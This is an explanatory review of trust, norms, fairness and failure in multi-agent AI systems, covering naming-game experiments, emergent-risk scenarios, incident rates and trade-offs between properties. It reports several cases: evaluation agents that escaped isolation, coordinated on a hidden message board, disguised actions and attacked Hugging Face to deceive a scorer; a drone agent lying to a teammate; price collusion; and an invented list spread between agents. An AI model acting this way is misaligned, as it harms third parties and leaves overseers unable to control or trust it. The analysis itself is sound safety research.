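Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the best-known experiment on norms among language models. They created 24 agents from one model. At each step, the program picked two at random, and each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. An agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its prompt did not mention a population, so nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

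The populations nevertheless agreed on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took no more than 15 rounds, where a round is as many encounters as there are agents. Populations of 200 also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when the model showed no preference on its first move and every letter should have had the same chance. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. They traced its origin in a game with two letters, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1. Agents chose M in 50.8% of first encounters and 48.7% of second ones, both consistent with no preference, but in 56.3% of third ones. By then, some agents had failed once with each letter. Those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent with an empty memory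 cannot reveal this preference, because it appears only after agents have met others.

The researchers then tried to overturn conventions. They started with a population that had only ever used one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. In human experiments with a similar design, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. For language models, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the group's bias favoured the established letter. The researchers tested the model with the 2% threshold in a different set-up from the one with the 67% threshold, using a population of 48 with a shorter memory. Since 2% of 48 is about one agent, an attacker who controlled only one member of such a group could change its convention.

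### How bias grows with the size of the group

A preference for M over Q harms nobody, but in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with eleven pairs of sensitive words, such as "man" and "woman". To study very large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then had simple simulated agents choose with those probabilities.

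Interaction sometimes amplified single agents' existing preferences, sometimes reversed them, and sometimes created preferences where there were none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models behaved almost identically, yet populations of two models converged on "her" and those of the other two on "his".

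Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o populations that chose between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. Above some threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

Anagnou and Salge point out that a convention above this threshold fails their third test, so the same behaviour can be a norm in a small group but not in a large one. An engineer who runs a trial with five agents may therefore see mixed outcomes, or even the opposite tendency, when the full system of 500 would always reach the same outcome.

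### Norms that agents infer and enforce

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had already shown that norms can also arise among agents that start without agreeing on any. Their agents infer a group's norms from its behaviour. Each agent draws a set of rules to obey at random, weighted by how probable it thinks they are, and later draws again. Agents that see it obey a rule become more confident in that rule and obey it more often themselves, so a tentative rule can become a real one. The rules can also be more detailed than a letter. For example, one requires an agent in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is polluted.

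Such norms are stable if no agent gains by deviating and each expects to comply at least a certain share of the time. Because no agent has to punish another, they meet the looser definitions of a norm but perhaps not the strictest one.

Language-model agents can enforce norms, but the results are mixed. Anagnou and Salge describe a game by Vallinder and Hughes (2025) in which twelve copies of a model decide how much to give one another, and new agents learn from the advice of the most successful. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o. When agents could give up resources to punish others, copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash punished one another so much that all of them ended up worse off. In an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), prompts made agents bold and vengeful. In two of the ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated,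 and agents that punished cheats were punished for it.

A newcomer also has to work out which of the group's habits are enforced. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, invented 48 pointless norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", so that no model could know them from training. Established agents shared their reasoning on exam questions only with agents that followed the norm, and answered all others with "No response." A newcomer that could remember its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when it ran on a leading model. Adding a component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped, but how much depended on the model and the type of norm.

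The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component also treated a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish" as required, when the others just happened to use them. Penalties for unnecessary copying did not stop this. In the hospital, a new robot might learn to give way to beds, but also to pause at a particular door because an older robot with a worn wheel always pauses there.

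### Fairness to agents and fairness to wards

A stable norm may still be unfair. Fairness among agents concerns how rewards, work and resources are divided between them, while fairness to the people served concerns how the service is divided between those people. A system can have one without the other. If each of the hospital's three robots makes seven deliveries, the work is shared equally, but the three wards they serve may receive 10, 10 and 1 of the 21 deliveries.

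Let $x_i$ be the benefit that person, ward or agent $i$ receives, let $n$ be their number and let $\bar x$ be the average. Four common measures are:

$$\text{Total}=\sum_i x_i\qquad \text{Worst-off share}=\frac{\min_i x_i}{\sum_i x_i}$$

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar x}\qquad \text{Jain}=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group receives everything. Jain's index, which comes from computer networking, is 1 when everyone receives the same amount and $k/n$ when $k$ of the $n$ members share everything equally and the others get nothing.

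Suppose the third ward is far away, so that serving all wards equally costs the hospital three deliveries:

| Deliveries to the wards | Total | Worst-off share | Gini | Jain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 5% | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 33% | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 33% | 0 | 1 |

The total favours the first plan, and the other measures favour the second. In the last row, a hospital that delivers almost nothing gets a perfect equality score, so nobody should report an equality measure alone. If the third ward asked for only one delivery, the first plan met every request and is not unfair. When wards have different needs, the share of requests met is therefore a better $x_i$ than the number of deliveries.

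A threshold can also miss the problem. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) gives "Gini < 0.3" as an example of a fairness norm that a monitor could check while a system runs. The plan that gives one ward a single delivery would meet this norm, although it would fail a check that required a worst-off share of at least, say, 20%.

Developers can also build fairness into training. In 2019, Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu proposed a reward that, apart from a constant, equals

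$$\frac{\bar x}{\varepsilon+|x_i/\bar x-1|}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It rises with the group's average and falls as agent $i$ moves away from that average in either direction. If each ward had its own robot and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the first plan would earn the robots about 13, 13 and 7, and the second would earn each of them 60. The two busy robots would then have a reason to help the third.

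Alqithami's system instead corrects agents after they have learned. It looks for violations of declared norms, estimates which agents are responsible, and adjusts their rewards or policies. In 87,480 simulated runs, it reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of the settings tested, typically by about 12%, and left total welfare almost unchanged. Its effect on inequality was mixed, so a hospital would have to measure how equally agents share as well as how often they break rules.

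### Fifteen ways for a group to fail

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that comes from interaction between agents. They built 15 small scenarios and chose a risk indicator for each in advance, which is an event or score that counts as failure. The table lists seven of the scenarios.

| Scenario | What counts as the failure | How often it occurred |
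|---|---|---|
| Three sellers of the same good set prices for ten rounds | Prices climb or stay high | 1 of 5 runs with plain prompts, 0 of 5 with advice to think long-term, 3 of 5 with a patient persona as well |
| One drone passes map values to another | It reports a false value | All 8 runs, and 72 of 128 reports |
| Ten agents advise a summariser on a false news story | The final verdict is "true" | 6 of 10 runs |
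| Five agents in a chain plan a treatment | The plan follows a senior clinician's mistake | 0 of 10 runs, or 10 of 10 if prompts mention the clinician's experience |
| A travel or trading team receives an ambiguous request | An agent that could ask what the user meant does not | Every run |
| A fast packing robot waits for a slow picking robot | A robot leaves its assigned role | 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0 of 10 with GPT-4o-mini |
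| Two agents try to pass a number through a censor | The number gets through | 0 of 10 runs |

The scenario with ambiguous requests gives the clearest evidence that agents that work well alone can fail as a group. GPT-4o asked for clarification every time when working alone but never did as part of a team, where it picked one of several towns called Springfield without checking. Most of the other scenarios have no comparison with a lone agent, so they show that groups fail but not that working in a group caused the failures.

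One experiment shows bias growing during a discussion. A moderator chose between two repairs for a faulty phone, only one of which was right. In four runs, the moderator started out favouring the right repair, but seven analysts argued for the wrong one and only three engineers for the right one. The moderator chose the wrong repair in all four. When there were seven engineers and three analysts, and the moderator started out favouring the wrong repair, it switched to the right one in three of four runs. The moderator apparently followed the larger group in both cases, which helps only when the larger group knows more.

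Some of the failures look less harmful when one considers who was harmed. In the drone scenario, the prompt told both drones to maximise the team's score first and their own second. In the run that Huang and colleagues report in detail, the first drone understated the value of the best location, overstated the value of the second best, and took the best for itself. In at least three of the four rounds, the pair still collected the highest total available, so the lies did not lower the team's score in those rounds. They were still unfair to the other drone and would ruin any map built from the first drone's messages.

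Another scenario gives three agents 20 cheap hours on a shared processor. Each needs six hours for the first stage of a job and four for the second, and cannot afford the expensive hours that follow. An agent that finishes a stage may move another to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, the first and third agents tended to exchange favours and finish their jobs, while the second finished nothing. Huang and colleagues count this as monopolisation. Under the scenario's rules, though, simple turn-taking would have used 18 cheap hours on three first stages, leaving too few for anyone to complete a job. The alliance completed two jobs instead of none, at the second agent's expense. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the goal is to maximise the total or the share of the worst-off agent, the same choice the hospital faces with its wards.

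Each condition also had very few runs, often between three and ten. The patient persona seems to encourage high prices, which occurred in three of the five runs with it and none of the five without it. If the persona had no effect, there would still be a one in twelve chance that all three high-price runs were ones with the persona. In a scenario about agents with conflicting cultural norms, all three runs with a mediator reached agreement, but the mediator also awarded the score that measured agreement.

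### Are the agents following a script?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models in the naming game, as in trust games, may be imitating published results rather than coordinating spontaneously. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory. Most recognised a coordination game, knew that players should repeat a successful choice, and in many cases predicted convergence. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes further matches more likely.

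Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this narrowing is a standard part of the game and that recognising the game does not determine which letter an agent should pick. Every model they asked also assumed that it faced a single opponent. If agents had kept the first letter that worked with one partner, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed.

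A slightly more complex script would not be enough to produce agreement either. Suppose there are two letters, and agents repeat a letter after a match and switch after a mismatch, as they nearly always did in their second encounter. When an agent using M meets one using Q, both switch, so the group contains as many of each letter as before. Agreement therefore needs something more, such as the influence of older memories. The reply is convincing about which letter wins and how minorities overturn it, but weaker on why agents seek agreement at all, because the prompt rewards them for it.

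Anagnou and Salge develop that last point. Telling an agent to maximise its points gives it a goal, so the experiment shows that language models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form on their own. A procurement agent told only to "get a good deal" has no score, so what it treats as important depends on its training. The same objection applies to the scenarios of Huang and colleagues. A remark about a clinician's experience raised the failure rate from 0% to 100%, so both figures reflect the prompt as much as the team.

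One answer is that real agents have prompts too. A hospital may tell its dispatcher which doctors are senior, and if that makes the dispatcher repeat those doctors' mistakes, the danger to patients is the same even though a sentence in a prompt caused it. This supports treating the experiments as warnings about particular designs, but not as estimates of how often such failures occur elsewhere.

A better answer is to change the prompt and see what survives. In another of Huang and colleagues' scenarios, five agents request computing power from a server with 20 units. If the requests add up to more than 20, each agent receives

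$$\text{request}\times\left(\frac{20}{\text{total requested}}\right)^2$$

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. An agent that asks for 8 while the others ask for 4 gets 5.6 and leaves them 2.8 each, and if all ask for 8, each gets only 2. The researchers tried prompts that prioritized the agent's own task, avoiding overload, or neither. The last two reduced the overload, but none eliminated it. The rule for dividing the resource seems to matter more here than the wording of the prompt, and a hard limit on requests would be a more promising fix than asking agents for restraint.

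Anagnou and Salge suggest running the tests on deployed systems as well. An engineer could replay a past situation from the logs with the channels for reward and punishment disabled, and see whether the pattern persists. The engineer should measure what the agents do, because a language model may apologise for breaking a norm, promise to change, and break it again.

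## Incidents in deployed systems

Records of deployed systems include conditions that no tester thought to create. They also show how real users respond when an agent goes wrong and how the failure harms their finances, data or health, whereas a simulation can only assign a score to such harm.

Incident records usually leave out the runs in which nothing happened, so the rate of incidents cannot be calculated from them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, notes that the general incident databases include failures only once they are public. Companies worry about their reputations, so the subtler failures they discover internally rarely appear. Most incidents also lack a comparison group. If agents that exchange messages cause damage, the record cannot show whether the same agents would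 have caused it without the messages.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some found a way to communicate, and hundreds then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack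 began, over 90% quickly joined in.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. So they looked for ways to deceive it, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. The program made no such check, and the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

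Wijk and colleagues used a language model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The main motive was learning about the scoring program for around 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. OpenAI instead describes looking up solutions as "a primary driver". Most agents showed both motives, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its actions.

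The agents divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the others. A few refused to join the attack, which they described as unethical or malicious.

### Which properties failed

| Property | What happened |
|---|---|
| Security | Agents obtained private data and credentials from Hugging Face, and later gained control of an OpenAI research cluster |
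| Safety | Agents harmed a company that had no part in the evaluation |
| Social norms | Agents mostly respected one another's requests to wait, but ignored the limits of their tasks |
| Cognitive trust | Agents followed instructions from senders they could not verify; one had doubts about the attack but continued after another wrote "GO" |
| Interpretability | Agents' reasoning was largely readable, but no monitor was reading it; about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised |

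It is debatable whether this was mainly a security failure. Hugging Face was attacked, but no person ordered the attack, and the attackers were parts of OpenAI's own system. OpenAI calls their behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rejects the label "rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. In Laprie's vocabulary, the incident was both a failure of OpenAI's system and a security failure at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's failure to contain its agents was an external fault for Hugging Face.

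The classification affects the remedy, which is different training if the model behaved badly, or better isolation and monitoring if it was badly contained. OpenAI's evidence supports both remedies. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI also estimates that the monitors it uses elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

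That test provides one comparison that the incident lacked, but a comparison between the group and a single agent is still missing. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things no single agent could have, but acknowledge that it is hard to be sure without further experiments. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the incident is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's products would behave this way.

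Even this unusually detailed record has gaps. The dates OpenAI set for the investigation excluded earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of its own cluster. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the text because there was so much of it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

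### The flash crash of 2010

Harmful interaction between automated agents is older than language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. Later that afternoon, the Dow Jones share index fell to 9.1% below its opening level before rebounding, according to Posner in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*.

The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. CNNMoney (2010) reported that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among those who bought the first contracts the program sold. The regulators found that these traders then resold many of the contracts, often to one another. This raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the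 contracts, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the program would go from selling 900 a minute to 4,500.

Chilton (2010), a member of the commission that regulates US futures markets, concludes in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Within minutes, traders who exploit price differences between markets had spread the disruption to others. The selling program had followed its rule correctly, and testing it alone in a calm market would probably have revealed no problem.

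The record of that day is better than most. Regulators analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), so they could compare the minutes of the crash with the uneventful hours around them. But data from a single crash cannot show how often a sale of this kind causes one.

### From incidents to rates

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, one divides it by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened:

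$$\hat\lambda=\frac{k}{E}$$

Here $k$ is the number of incidents and $E$ is the exposure, for instance in runs or hours. Suppose three hospitals each report four collisions between a robot and a person in one year:

| Hospital | Collisions | Deliveries | Robot hours | Collisions per 1,000 deliveries | Collisions per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
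| C | 4 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Hospital A has 25 times as many collisions per delivery as hospital C. Hospital B has fewer collisions than A per delivery but more per hour, because its robots make short, frequent trips. The rate per delivery is more useful for deciding whether to send a robot or a porter, and the rate per hour is more useful for deciding how long robots should share a corridor with patients.

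Four incidents are also too few to show whether A or B is safer. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate, a count of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of 1.1 to 10.2 a year. C looks safer than both, but only if its staff report as large a share of collisions as the others do. If C's staff report one in ten collisions and B's staff report all of them, B and C have the same collision rate per delivery.

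The Hugging Face incident shows how much the choice of exposure can matter. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, so the first row uses an assumed range of 20,000 to 100,000 for "tens of thousands".

| Agents considered | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | 20,000–100,000 | 0.7–3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
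| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

This incident counts as one event for estimating how often evaluations lead to break-ins. None of these figures is the probability that another evaluation would end in a break-in. The agents influenced one another, so their 700 decisions to join are not 700 independent events. Counting the roughly 17,600 attacker actions reported in eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* would be even more misleading. A count of one is compatible with a long-run average of 0.03 to 5.6 break-ins over the same exposure.

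A low rate does not guarantee few incidents either. If ChatGPT's usual safeguards reduced the risk per run 100-fold but people used the model for 100 times as many equally risky runs, the expected number of incidents would stay the same.

Incidents range in severity from harmless bumps to broken hips, so the hospital should report a separate rate for each severity class, such as no injury, minor injury and serious injury. The rate for the most serious class will be the least certain because it has the fewest events.

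Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, can provide earlier and more plentiful evidence than harmful incidents. OpenAI dates the first message of this kind between its agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity made an internal service unavailable, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know the significance of the messages. The repairs happened to erase the message board, and agents built a new one within days.

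A rising number of near misses can mean that a system is becoming more dangerous or that people are getting better at noticing problems. To tell the difference, the hospital would have to keep its monitoring and its definition of a near miss constant. It also can't assume a fixed number of near misses per accident, because a new safeguard might stop minor events without affecting serious ones.

### Testing the assembled system

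In mid-2025, four AI agents spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. They were part of AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 had invented the list. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof. People repeatedly told them that there was no list, but each agent still lost more than eight hours. Using models from different companies did not stop the error from spreading.

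The Gradient Institute's earlier study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describes six ways in which agents under one organisation's control can fail together:

| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error passes to others and grows |
| Communication failures | Agents misread, lose or leave out information |
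| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's mistakes |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or will do |
| Mixed motives | Agents that pursue separate targets produce a bad joint result |

The contact list combines at least the first and fourth. The 2026 study extends the analysis to agents from several organisations, with or without shared rules. It adds failures such as price collusion and damage to shared infrastructure or markets, including events like the flash crash. It also covers who can intervene. For example, Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could stop them running.

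Both studies argue that testing agents separately is not enough. In one of the 2025 study's invented examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A second agent takes this to mean the problem is over and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes another blackout. Each agent could have passed its own tests, because the fault lies in how the second agent interprets the first agent's report.

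The argument is convincing, but testing the whole system is hard. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and that agents adapt to one another, so most tests have to simplify. The Hugging Face incident shows a further difficulty, because OpenAI did not know its isolated agents had become a team. Testers therefore have to look for unintended connections between agents before they can decide what the whole system is.

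The 2025 study recommends four stages, each of which exposes people to more potential harm than the last:

1. Simulations of simplified situations.
2. Tests in a realistic but isolated copy of the environment.
3. A small pilot in real use, with additional safeguards and human oversight.
4. Full deployment with monitoring.

If results at one stage contradict those of the stage before, the team should find out why before continuing. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between the simulation and the real world, with a larger factor for less trustworthy simulations. With a factor of 4, a simulated rate of 0.5% becomes 2%. The factor is a judgement. If the simulation produced no failures, the multiplied rate is still zero, so it would be better to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 independent simulated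 deliveries without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%, which a factor of 4 raises to about 1.2%.

A pilot can provide much of the information that incident records lack. The hospital can log every delivery, including the uneventful ones, and compare the robots with porters or with a single robot doing the same work. But people supervise a pilot more closely, so they may fix coordination errors before anyone counts them, and the system may do worse once they step back. The hospital could reduce this problem by recording each human intervention as a near miss and using the simulator to check what would have happened without it.

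## How the properties support and oppose one another

A change that improves one property often affects others. For example, a pilot that logs every delivery makes failures easier to trace but also creates a file of patients' names, wards and medicines. One property may support another or conflict with it. Two properties may also overlap, so that one test partly covers both, or be independent, so that a good result for one is little evidence of the other.

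### Overlap and independence

Robustness and security overlap because a lost message does the same damage whether a thick wall or a thief blocked it. They differ in whether an adversary chose the disturbance. Suppose the robots send 1,000 messages a day, ten of which prevent collisions. If interference blocks 1% of messages at random, it blocks one of those ten about once every ten days. A thief who can block 1% of messages and knows which ones prevent collisions blocks all ten every day.

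Security does not guarantee robustness. Digital signatures stop outsiders from forging messages, but a robot that mistakes a reflection for an obstacle will still sign its incorrect report. A robust team can also leak private information, since it might complete every delivery while broadcasting patients' names over a radio channel that anyone can receive. However, a proof that a team is robust to every disturbance up to some limit does establish one part of security, because it also covers an attacker's attempts to disrupt the team within that limit.

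Reliability and safety are largely independent, since a robot can deliver every sample on time and still knock people over on the way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gave single web agents 375 tasks and a set of policies to follow, such as obtaining the user's consent. On average, the agents broke a policy in more than a third of the tasks they completed.

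A system can also be safe but useless, like the two robots whose cautious shield prevented collisions mostly by keeping them in place. A benchmark that reports only safety cannot distinguish such a team from one that is also useful. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 report only safety, including six of the nine for multiagent systems.

Two properties can be partly independent. In the large experiment on learned teams, for example, teams that cooperated well were also robust to mild disturbances, but the link weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

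### Support, and when it fails

Interpretability can help people calibrate their trust. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that people will trust an autonomous system to act safely only if it clearly and demonstrably does so. But an explanation that does not make wrong plans easier to recognise may only increase over-reliance, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

Social norms, such as one-way streets, can keep a fleet of robots safe without a central controller whose breakdown would stop them all, but this depends on the robots obeying the norms. If each of ten robots independently obeys a rule 99% of the time, all ten obey it only about 90% of the time. A norm can also be stable and harmful, like the high prices that the pricing algorithms sustained.

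Security supports most of the other properties because it protects the evidence for them. If an outsider can edit a robot's delivery record, the dispatcher cannot use that record to calibrate its trust in the robot.

### Records against privacy

To trace a failure, engineers need to know what each agent read, which may include sensitive data such as a medical diagnosis. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined 100 tasks for each of five models and found that agents sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. The logs contained such data even more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sensitive data reached tools in 74% of tasks and logs in 85%. A model may leave a diagnosis out of what it sends to a tool but still mention it in the reasoning that the log preserves.

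Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, while European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. One compromise is to log the type of information and its route, such as "diagnosis, dispatcher to robot B", without the diagnosis itself. Such a log would reveal an improper disclosure, but not that the dispatcher had misread a dose. The figures for tracing and for leakage come from different systems, so they do not show how much harder tracing would become if the hospital removed details from its logs.

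### Noise against accuracy and fairness

Differential privacy hides individuals by adding noise, which harms small groups most. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients on each ward after adding Laplace noise, the usual choice for counts. The average error is $1/\varepsilon$ patients, whatever the size of the ward. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the error averages two patients, which is 1% of a ward of 200 but 20% of a ward of ten. If the dispatcher assigns robots according to these counts, the small ward will have too many or too few far more often than the large one.

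Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found a similar effect in neural networks in 2019. Differentially private training limits each example's influence and adds noise, and it reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples. Their evidence comes from single models, but the same mechanism should operate when several hospitals train their robots together.

*AgentLeak*'s filter on internal messages has already illustrated the conflict between privacy and usefulness in teams. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) measured both properties in teams whose agents each reveal harmless information that becomes sensitive when combined. For example, one robot might reveal which pharmacy it visited and another which patient it served. When each agent reasoned about what the person asking might be trying to learn, leakage fell, but so did performance on legitimate requests. A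 defence in which agents consulted one another before answering achieved a better balance, so the conflict depends partly on how the defence is designed.

### Redundancy against confidentiality

Redundancy makes a system more reliable but gives an attacker more places to look. Suppose that each year an attacker has a 1% chance of destroying the delivery list on a server, a 1% chance of altering it and a 1% chance of reading it. With three independent servers, the chance of losing every copy falls to one in a million, and the chance that the attacker alters a majority of them falls to 0.03%, but the chance that the attacker reads at least one copy rises to almost 3%. Redundancy improves availability and integrity but harms confidentiality. If all three servers run the same software, one weakness may expose them all, which would remove much of the improvement.

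The evidence from teams fits this, although it comes from adding agents and links in general. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that the arrangement of agents affects who receives leaked information much more than how often leaks occur. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a centrally coordinated team. Neither result shows how much reliability the extra agents or links added. To decide whether a second message path is worthwhile, the hospital would have to measure lost deliveries and leaked facts with and without it.

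### Fairness against total benefit

Equal service for the three wards cost the hospital three of its 21 deliveries. In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis proved a limit on this kind of loss. They assumed that each of $n$ recipients could obtain the same maximum benefit if the system served that recipient alone, and that any mixture of two possible divisions is also possible. Choosing the division that is best for the worst-off recipient then reduces the total by at most

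$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

The loss from making a plan fair is at most 11% for two recipients, 25% for three and 67% for ten. It can be zero if the unfair plan was also wasteful, for instance because two robots kept queuing for the same lift.

This conflict has less experimental evidence than the others. Alqithami's simulations had mixed effects on inequality, so they do not show how much is lost when the division is fairer. The shared-processor scenario had only three agents, and its rules made equal shares unusually wasteful.

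### What each measurement needs for comparison

A score on any one of these properties means little by itself. A leak rate, for example, depends on a list of what each recipient is allowed to know.

| Property | What to measure | Main evidence | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failures per demand or period | Statistical tests, service records | Operational profile and definition of failure |
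| Safety | Forbidden events, their probability and severity | Proofs, tests, incident rates | Agreed limit on harm, with task success alongside |
| Robustness | Performance during a disturbance | Fault injection | The same system undisturbed |
| Security | Successful attacks and the damage they do | Adaptive attack tests | Threat model, and a run with no attacker |
| Interpretability | Correct forecasts, causes and attributions | Experiments with people, replay | What the system does when one factor changes |
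| Cognitive trust | Reliance on correct and on wrong reports | Formal models, experiments | The other agent's actual record |
| Social norms | Compliance, and whether it depends on sanctions | Proofs, simulations | Runs without reward or punishment |
| Privacy | $\varepsilon$, or facts that reach the wrong recipient | Proofs, leakage tests | Data without the person, or permitted recipients |
| Fairness | Worst-off share, Gini or Jain | Simulations, service records | Each recipient's needs, and the total benefit |

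### Standards and law

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework discusses robustness under validity and reliability. It says that the characteristics can conflict, for instance interpretability with privacy, but it has no category for norms among agents or for one agent's trust in another.

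NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so the wording on fairness may well change. NIST's newer documents deal with agents more directly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives voluntary advice that covers systems with several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems (2026) is open for comment until 18 December. Both documents use "super intelligence" where older ones used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order of 29 September (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

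The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover the subject in several documents. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, with the relevant characteristics depending on the system and its context. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, observe that such frameworks typically do not set common measurements that extend to multiagent systems. A hospital could therefore have a well-run AI management system without ever having tested how its robots work together.

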